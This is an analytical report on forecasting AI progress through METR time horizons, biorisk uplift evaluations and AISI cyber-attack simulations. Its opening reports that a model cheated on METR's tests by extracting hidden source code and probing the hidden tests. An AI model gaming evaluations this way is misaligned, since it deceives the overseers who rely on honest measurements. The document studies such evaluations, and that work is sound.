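In June 2026 METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had to approve the summary before publication. METR had caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests that would score its work.

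METR estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. Counting these runs as failures lowers the estimate, and counting them as successes raises it. Neither choice is clearly right, because nobody knows whether the model could have solved the tasks without cheating.

If the horizon doubles every four months, it takes log₂(6.3) × 4, or about 11 months, to go from 11.3 to 71 hours, and about 18 months to go from 11.3 to 270. A forecaster would expect a horizon of 167 hours in 16 months if they start from the lowest value, or in 5 months if they start from the middle one. At the highest value, the model has already passed 167 hours. Measuring the human engineers' times more accurately would not help to decide between these dates. If newer models cheat more than older ones, the choice of scoring rule will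 also change the slope of the trend.

Developers could also inflate the results without any cheating by the model. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The tasks' topics were public, so a company that trained its model on similar problems could raise its horizon, perhaps without meaning to. One commenter replied that the evidence for exponential growth is the whole six-year trend, along with similar trends on other tests. This defends the trend well, but it doesn't make any single model's horizon more reliable.

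### Human time and difficulty for AI

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises by the same amount each time its human time doubles. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required only that it never fall as human time increases. In a second analysis they used item-response theory, the family of methods that includes the Rasch model, to estimate each task's difficulty from which AI models succeeded at it, and then compared that difficulty with the task's human time.

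They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. An AI model that can do 3-minute tasks can therefore do many 30-minute tasks too. Going from 3 to 30 minutes took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart. So the logarithm of human time is not quite an interval scale of ability, even on the tasks METR chose.

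To test the new curves, Nguyen and Fithian fitted them to some families of tasks and predicted the results on others. Their curves had better average scores than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy they used. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. Some of those models' new horizons lie outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. In March METR had said that letting AI difficulty differ from human time would have an unclear effect but was relatively unlikely to move horizons that far. That was too optimistic for these models. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

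Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly match METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). This helps METR's case because the chart's overall shape reflects how the models compare on all the tasks and hardly depends on the faulty stretch. Nguyen and Fithian say explicitly that they do not dispute the exponential growth.

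Their result is more worrying for the next few years than for the past. They see no reason to expect the straight line to continue for tasks longer than today's. The stretch from 2 to 30 minutes, where difficulty is flat, covers 3.9 doublings, a little more than the 3.4 between 16 hours and a working month. If difficulty is just as flat in that longer range, models could cross it within a few months. If difficulty rises steeply there, they could take years, and a trend fitted to shorter tasks would predict neither.

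Human time is a poor guide to AI difficulty in some other kinds of work. METR found only a weak connection in tests of video understanding. OpenAI found that the price paid for freelance software jobs, which should roughly track the hours they take, didn't correlate with a model's success, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why. Even where the method works, horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for mathematics and software, which are similar to each other. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied the method to a set of mathematical puzzles, concludes that a horizon summarises results on a particular benchmark and is not a constant of the model.

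### Uncertain human times

METR also treats its human times as exactly known, though many come from a few attempts or an expert's guess. In November 2026 a pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed much more:

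- Including the uncertainty in the human times made the horizons' confidence intervals 14% wider.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. An engineer who gives up after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that.
- If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one engineer typically differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3.

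With a 3.6-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 moves a forecast by 4.3 months, and counting the failed attempts brings it forward by less than two months. Kwa had expected this because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so ordinary errors in timing them barely affect the slope. He argues that it doesn't matter whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds for the same reason.

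The doubling time would change if the errors grew with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger engineers for the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data. Suppose METR timed ordinary engineers on the one-hour tasks, but engineers who work twice as fast on the 16-hour ones. Those long tasks would take an ordinary engineer 32 hours, so a model that went from the one-hour tasks to the long ones would have improved by five doublings instead of four. If that took 16 months, the doubling time would be 3.2 months instead of 4. If experts had instead guessed twice the true time for the long tasks, the doubling time would be 5.3 months.

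Kwa says his colleague Tom Cunningham has the same worry. Most of METR's longer tasks have no measured human times, so a consistent error in estimating those times could have distorted the apparent speed-up in progress in 2025. The recent doubling time of three or four months is therefore less certain than the finding that horizons have grown exponentially since 2019.

### Two versions of the scale, one main source

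Some forecasters join horizons from METR's old and new task sets into one series. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), an independent researcher's audit of public evidence up to August 2026, tested whether this is valid by comparing the horizons of seven models that METR had tested on both sets. A doubling on the old scale corresponded to 1.206 doublings on the new one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. If the new tasks had changed every horizon by the same factor, it would have corresponded to exactly one doubling.

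This stretching of the scale explains most of the change in METR's doubling times. Dividing the old times of 165 and 109 days by 1.206 gives 137 and 90, close to the new ones of 131 and 89. So the faster growth in the January revision came largely from the new tasks. METR said much the same at the time. It thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it regarded the new set as an improvement worth a slight change in what it measured. That choice is reasonable, but it means that comparing the 89 days in the January revision with the 3.6 months (about 110 days) in the November one can't show that progress has slowed.

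Costa acknowledges that seven models can't show much. He estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference between two versions of a test would take 31 models. He recommends that anyone revising a test run a planned set of weak and strong models on both versions.

He also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his collection, or 73%, came from METR's January 2026 measurements. Results that share tasks and methods can share errors, so these shouldn't be counted as 52 independent confirmations. Anyone who cites several forecasts that all rest on METR's chart has the same problem. He selected the collection himself, so the percentage doesn't describe all research on AI progress. He doesn't blame METR, whose openness about its limits made the audit possible.

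Data linking time horizons to other measures are also scarce. Only seven of the 62 systems in Costa's collection had both a METR horizon and an estimate of training compute. A forecaster who wanted to connect compute trends like Cotra's to time horizons would have to rely on those seven systems.

### Test tasks and real work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He criticises the small and biased sample of people METR timed, but his first objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. He takes much of the evidence for this from METR's own paper. A computer has to be able to score every task, which leaves little room for value judgements. The tasks don't involve working with or against other agents, they rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and few of them have severe consequences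 for a mistake.

METR found further evidence for this objection in a follow-up study of AI-written changes to real software projects, described in *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The projects' maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the automatic tests, for example because they break other code or ignore the project's conventions. The reviewer adds that the models might succeed after some feedback, as human contributors often do.

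Kwa accepts that automatically scored tasks tend to overestimate real-world performance. Companies can train models on anything a computer can score, so METR would have to make tasks more realistic than the companies' own. He still defends the rate of improvement on software and research tasks as a valid result. Witkin's criticism is strong against the claim that a model with a 12-hour horizon can replace 12 hours of an engineer's job. It is much weaker against the growth rate, because tasks that were equally unrealistic throughout would overstate the horizon without changing how fast it grows.

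In November 2026 the technology writer Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the slope is wrong too. He used data OpenAI and Google had published on how often AI agents succeed at their researchers' actual work. He calculated that the agents succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates on METR's scale were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and he found that the gap was growing.

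Naam derived those estimates from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, counting every five points as one doubling of the horizon, rather than from METR's measurements. Part of the gap has a harmless explanation. METR times skilled engineers who are new to the problem, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges this but notes that the gap is well over tenfold. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by about 18 months, and a growing gap would delay it by more.

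The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allow a rough check of whether the gap is growing. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we represent each range by its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), METR's formula gives the following horizons.

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
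|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew nearly as fast as METR's, though from a much lower level, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. Naam used 80%, which helps explain why he found slow progress. The 80% row is sensitive to small changes in the data because it extends a curve far beyond the two points that define it. If the success rate on the longer tasks in October had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes and its doubling time under 8 months, while the 50% row would barely have changed. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress.

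Success depended on the kind of work as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. The time a task takes a human would, by itself, be a poor predictor of agents' success at a company where the mix of tasks keeps changing.

Growth in the 50% horizon has therefore held up well in the reanalyses of METR's data and, more tentatively, in OpenAI's own work, but the level has not. OpenAI's figure of 2.2 hours is 6.2 doublings short of a working month. At five months per doubling, the horizon would reach a month in about May 2029, two years later than the date from METR's chart. A forecaster has good reason to use the 2027 date for month-long software tasks that a computer can check. For a month of a researcher's ordinary work, 2029 is the better guess, and the models'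 failures at judgement suggest that even this may be too early.

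## AI help with biological weapons

METR can chart AI's progress at writing software because a computer checks whether each program works. Nobody can check in the same way whether AI would help someone make a biological weapon, since the direct test would be to let people try. Developers have instead described the danger in words and looked for signs of it in safer tests.

### Thresholds without numbers

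In 2025 Anthropic's safety policy had a threshold called CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote that a model reaches it if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" (some training in science or engineering) in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons. OpenAI's counterpart is a "High" rating under its Preparedness Framework. The technology site BGR quotes the definition for biology as "meaningful assistance" that enables novices with basic relevant training to create biological or chemical threats.

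Neither definition contains a number, and it isn't obvious which number would fit. Suppose model A raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000, and model B raises it from 10% to 15%. Researchers call the improvement people get from using AI "uplift". Model A's uplift is larger as a ratio (5 versus 1.5), but model B adds more than a thousand times as many successes per attempt. Two careful evaluators could therefore disagree about which model helps "significantly".

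### From quiz questions to a laboratory

Researchers can run several kinds of test that don't involve making a biological weapon. Each is a proxy, so anyone who infers danger from its results has to assume something the test doesn't measure.

| Test | What researchers measure | What they still have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Whether a model knows relevant facts | It can apply them when an experiment goes wrong |
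| Troubleshooting questions | Whether a model can solve problems that experts describe | A novice can describe the problem and spot a bad answer |
| Planning trials | Whether people write better plans with AI | They can carry the plans out |
| Laboratory trials | Whether people complete harmless tasks more often with AI | The help extends to a whole project, including getting materials and avoiding notice |

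*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for Epoch AI, reviews the biological tests of eight developers. Automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Such tests are easy to repeat and allow comparisons between companies, but models soon scored near the maximum on most of them. Many questions in one common set resemble a science quiz. In another set, the model must find mistakes that researchers planted in published laboratory instructions, although anyone in a real laboratory could look up the correct version.

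The Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT, is much harder. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio designed the questions so that nobody could find the answers online. Answering them means working out what went wrong in an experiment, which often takes practical knowledge that experts seldom write down. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. Ho and Berg consider this test substantially more informative than the other two, and I see no reason to disagree. But the expert who wrote each question had already noticed the problem and described it in the right terms, and a novice might do neither.

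Developers still use the VCT, and some now state its limits. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the test measures virology knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". Beam's developers also left out 172 of the 279 questions because they require images, so Beam's score can't be compared with scores on the full test.

In a planning trial, people try to plan how to acquire a weapon, some with AI and some with only the internet, and graders score the plans. Anthropic ran one for Claude Opus 4 and set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times the internet group's score. That group scored 25%. Ho and Berg point out that this implies a threshold of 125%, and Anthropic hadn't published the scoring range that might explain it. The company may have had good reasons to keep the marking scheme secret, but outsiders can't tell what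 the threshold meant.

Ho and Berg conclude that a low score on such tests is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. Once models scored well, people could not tell from the tests whether the models were dangerous.

### A forecast that was five years late

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that tried to connect test results to risk. The Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had reached certain capabilities by early 2026. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 of them reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The table gives the experts' median answers.

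| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The Institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

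That forecast was wrong by at least five years, and its target was precise enough to make the error clear. The forecast may have been wrong partly because nobody had yet measured the threshold value. According to the study's abstract, the Institute tested teams of virologists only after seeing how much weight the experts put on this result. The participants therefore had to guess how well the virologists would do as well as how fast AI would improve. Some of them may have been right about AI but overestimated the virologists.

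The separate claim that matching the virologists raises the annual risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5% has not yet been tested. The chance of a year without an epidemic is 99.7% at the lower risk and 98.5% at the higher, so an uneventful 2028 would hardly favour either figure. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 90 uneventful years to triple the odds of the lower figure relative to the higher one.

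Oddly, the experts gave a slightly higher risk if AI did well on a written test than if it enabled half of all non-experts to make a virus, which is much closer to the danger. The two medians are close enough that this may be noise. The experts may also have treated the test as a sign of other abilities. Someone who expects AI to match virologists after 2030, but is told to assume that it happens by early 2026, will probably imagine that AI's other abilities have arrived early too. So the 1.5% doesn't have to mean that the ability to answer these questions would by itself make the risk five times as high.

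### A trial with 153 novices

The most direct evidence on uplift comes from a randomized trial that the non-profit Active Site ran between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The participants worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five harmless tasks that require skills similar to those needed to make a virus. The staff who judged their work didn't know which group they were in.

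The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show that AI was useless, let alone harmful. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

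After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI making novices anywhere from a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely to succeed. The researchers put the chance of any positive effect at about 85%. If the logarithm of the multiplier is roughly normally distributed, the same interval implies about a 13% chance that AI at least doubled the success rate.

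Other results also point to a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers monitored, more people reached the stage in the AI group than in the internet group. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. On another task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to copy from a video than from text. People who used AI more did not do better on the cell task, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

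The trial makes a very large uplift unlikely for novices who used the models of mid-2025 under these conditions. It can't exclude a doubling, and it didn't measure how much the models of late 2026 would help. The participants received a fully equipped laboratory and all their materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks and learn to use the models better. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

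The trial also covered only novices. Trained people can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers, so AI could help them more than it helped the participants. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

### Too late about the test, too hopeful about the help

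The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts of how many participants would complete the core sequence.

| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
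| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the worst forecasts despite knowing the work best, though 17 people are too few for a firm comparison. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the tasks are for a beginner.

Participants in the earlier study expected AI to do well on the VCT years later than it did. These forecasters expected AI to help novices much more than it did. When researchers gave novices AI of the same generation as the AI that passed the test, they found little improvement. The two groups were mostly asked about different things, but together their errors are a good reason not to assume that AI becomes dangerous when it reaches a particular VCT score.

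The second survey also gives a rough check on the 1.5%. Parry and colleagues ran it after o3 had matched the virologists, so the condition in the earlier study had been met. The median estimate of the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the earlier experts had given without the condition. This suggests that few people raised their estimate fivefold once AI met the condition, but it doesn't refute the earlier estimate, because the respondents were different people and more of them were superforecasters.

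Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial with newer models found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. They didn't expect that result soon, and their median forecast of the AI group's success rate was 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. A repeat could show within months whether they are underestimating AI again.

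### Treating a threshold as reached

Developers had to make decisions before any of these results were available. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections called ASL-3, including filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model had reached the threshold that required these protections, but its policy also required them if the company had not yet determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Claude Opus 4 had done clearly better than an earlier model on some of the proxy tasks, and Anthropic could no longer rule the danger out.

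OpenAI still rated o3 below High in June 2025, two months after the model had matched the virologists. In July the company released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on it, and treated it as High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. *ChatGPT Agent*, a blog post on the release, says the model performed about as well as o3 on OpenAI's tests. The ability to use tools may have justified the new rating, but the test scores gave forecasters no reason to expect it that month.

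Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The company now puts less emphasis on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on overall risk, according to *Section 2* of a reader's notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The policy has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, and another for novel ones, CB-2. The definition of CB-1 on the notes' *CB Threat Models* page is very close to that of the old CBRN-3, including the word "significantly".

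| Date | Model | Developer's position on help with known weapons |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Not determined, stronger safeguards applied |
| June 2025 | o3 | Below High |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High without definitive evidence |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Treated as High without definitive evidence |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | CB-1 likely crossed, according to the reader's notes |
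| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as having CB-1 capabilities |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Treated as having CB-1 capabilities |
| September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Treated as having CB-1 capabilities |

(OpenAI repeated its wording for GPT-5 almost exactly. The last three rows come from Anthropic's system cards for Mythos 5 and Opus 5 and from Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*.)

Uncertainty about novel weapons has also led to the opposite verdict. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. By then the company had changed the definition of CB-2. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a ConductAtlas page that tracks the policy's wording, the threshold used to be about assisting moderately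 resourced teams with expert support. Now a model has to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but in ConductAtlas's paraphrase it looks more like a higher bar, because a model can greatly help a team without replacing its best scientist.

The evidence for the CB-2 verdicts is also hard to renew. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on the later Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that this evidence depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work, and knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had raised a similar worry in February in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model under ASL-3 but thought the company's process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for later models.

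### Is this a crossing?

Boaz Barak of OpenAI defended the company's decision on ChatGPT agent. He said OpenAI couldn't be sure the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends the same approach to other developers. Ho and Berg found little strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make weapons, but still thought Anthropic was largely justified.

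A rough calculation supports using safeguards. In the 2025 study, the experts thought that safeguards and DNA screening together would lower the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. If the epidemic killed 100,000 people, that reduction would prevent an expected 850 deaths a year. With only a 10% chance that AI is this capable, the measures would still prevent an expected 85. These estimates are untested, and part of the benefit comes from screening, which AI companies don't control. But Anthropic reports that its filters add only a moderate amount of computing and block some harmless questions by mistake, so a company could find them worthwhile without thinking the danger probable.

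Critics can reply that when a company says a model may have reached a threshold, it is describing its own uncertainty and not the model. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, found the existing studies immature and often speculative. The novice trial strengthens this objection because its participants used some of the models in question, Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 for the last two weeks, and the AI group as a whole did not complete the core sequence more often. This doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake, since the companies didn't have the result in time and the trial was too small to rule out a meaningful uplift. But it would be wrong to cite May or July 2025 as the date when AI became able to give novices substantial help.

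The defence seems right about what the companies should have done, but the objection seems right about what anyone can learn from it. When a company can no longer rule out a danger depends on how good its tests are. A company with weak tests will reach that point early, and finding a better test can delay it even if the model stays the same. If a company instead treats uncertainty as a reason to call a threshold uncrossed, as Anthropic did with CB-2, weak tests delay the conclusion that it has been crossed. The news site gentic.news argues that poor measurement biases such verdicts towards "not crossed", but adds that Anthropic introduced protections for both kinds of weapon anyway.

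Developers could keep the precaution and make their statements more informative by publishing a probability. A statement such as "We think there is a 15% chance that this model meets our definition, and we apply the safeguards above 5%" would let readers see whether the next model is more dangerous or only less well understood. Tests hard enough for a model to fail would also help. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* argues for such tests because high scores on easy ones don't show whether a model offers more than a web search. The paper also considers the possibility that people succeed at a hard test both with and without AI. That would be alarming, but safeguards on AI would then do little to reduce the risk.

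## AI-run attacks on computer networks

Researchers can test an AI system's ability to break into computers much more directly than its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. They can build a network with flaws in it, let the system attack, and check automatically whether it reached the protected data. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government organisation, has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023 and has estimated how fast those skills are improving. Trend extrapolation is therefore more likely to work here than it was for biological weapons.

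### Two estimates in three months

AISI gives AI models short, self-contained security tasks, such as taking a program apart to find a weakness and then using it. Like METR, it calculates a time horizon for each model, but at 80% success. Experts were timed on just over a third of the tasks, and AISI relies on expert estimates for the rest. Each model may read and write up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

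In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first models trained to reason appeared. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend didn't depend on a single model. This check couldn't show whether the trend depended on the tasks or the token limit, which were the same for every model.

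In April two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend implied. AISI wrote in May that it couldn't tell whether this was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Its tasks were too short to show which. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. METR had the same difficulty with the strongest models it tested.

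Other groups have found similar rates. AISI calculates that METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten security professionals, estimated doubling times of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

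### Whether either estimate could have helped

Suppose that in February 2026 a government wanted to secure its networks before AI models could do tasks eight times as long as they could then. Eightfold growth is three doublings, which would take 24 months by the November estimate and 14 by the February one. If the jump in April lasts, both estimates are too long.

The estimates could still have been useful as the latest dates to plan for, because even 24 months is a short time to secure a government's networks, but they were no use as the earliest dates. A department that postponed the work because it thought it had at least 14 months would have made a mistake it could not have detected from the data.

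The token limit caused a larger problem. It mattered little until late 2025, because most models soon got stuck and extra tokens rarely helped. Working with the security company Irregular, AISI found that models since then can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

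The table shows how long a forecaster would then expect to wait for a horizon of 20 hours. AISI estimates that an expert would need that long to complete its simulated attack on a company network.

| Token limit per task | Horizon, mid-2026 | Doublings to 20 hours | Months, doubling every 4.7 months | Months, doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 2 hours | 3.3 | 15.6 | 26.6 |
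| 50 million | 14 hours | 0.5 | 2.4 | 4.1 |

At the faster rate, the choice of token limit moves the date by 13 months. By May, a model had completed the simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens. A forecast based on the 2.5-million-token figures would have put this more than a year too late. The comparison is rough, because 60% is below the 80% success rate used in AISI's horizon and the simulation is a different kind of task.

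AISI also found that, for models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens. A doubling time of 4.7 months would fall to 2.9 months if that trend steepened by the same proportion.

The limit kept AISI's results comparable over time, and without it the best models succeeded so often that nobody could calculate a horizon. But attackers face no such limit. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the Opus rate, 2.5 million tokens cost about $2, far less than a criminal would pay to get into a company's database.

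### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI's simulation, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers on four connected subnetworks. The AI model starts with access to the network but no passwords, and has to explore it, steal login details, move from machine to machine and finally copy data from a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes as grouped into nine milestones.

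AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports the first complete runs. The later results below come mainly from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. All the models could use up to 100 million tokens.

| Model | Average steps | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
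| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | | 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable American models, July | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 runs in its first test. AISI later reported 3 of 10. A result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, so the table can't rank models with similar scores.

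GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. Some forecasters might therefore prefer to predict how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. Before Kimi K3's release, AISI estimated this lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025. Kimi K3's lag depends on whether one counts steps or complete runs. By average steps completed, Kimi K3 (July) was level with Opus 4.6 (February), a lag of five months. It completed a full run only about three months after Mythos Preview was first reported to have done so.

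### Steady progress that looks sudden

The number of complete runs can jump while a model improves steadily. Suppose each of the 32 steps succeeds independently with probability p, and the run ends at the first failure. The chance of completing the attack is then p³², and the average number of steps completed is p + p² + … + p³².

| Success per step | Average steps | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
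| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |

In 10 tests, a model will probably complete no runs at the first of these levels and about five at the last, although its success rate on each step has risen by only eight percentage points. This is also why two models can score about the same on single tasks and very differently on a long attack. UC Today reports that Mythos Preview performed broadly as well on AISI's apprentice-level tasks as its rivals, including Opus 4.6, which completed no runs of the simulation.

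Fermi's team had a similar problem with neutron counts that shot up near the critical layer, and solved it by plotting the inverse. Here the average number of steps completed can partly serve the same purpose. If the formula were right, Opus 4.6's average of 16 would imply a success rate of about 95.3% per step and a complete run in 22% of attempts. A forecaster who knew that average would have expected a complete run soon, before anyone had seen one.

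However, the formula overestimates how often models complete a run. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps implies that it would complete 46% of its runs, but it completed 30%. Kimi K3's average of 17 implies 25%, but it completed 10%. An average of 28.5 implies 80%, but the most capable models completed 60% and 70%. Chance could explain any one of these gaps. For example, a model with a 22% chance of completing each run would fail ten in a row about 9% of the time. But the estimate is too high in every case, which suggests that the steps aren't both equally hard and independent.

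One very hard step can hold a model back. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, and AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the skill for that step or the ability to keep a long plan going. If a model always succeeds at 31 steps but succeeds at the other only 10% of the time, it completes 10% of its runs. A new model that learns that one skill will improve suddenly, and the earlier model's average won't show how close that improvement is.

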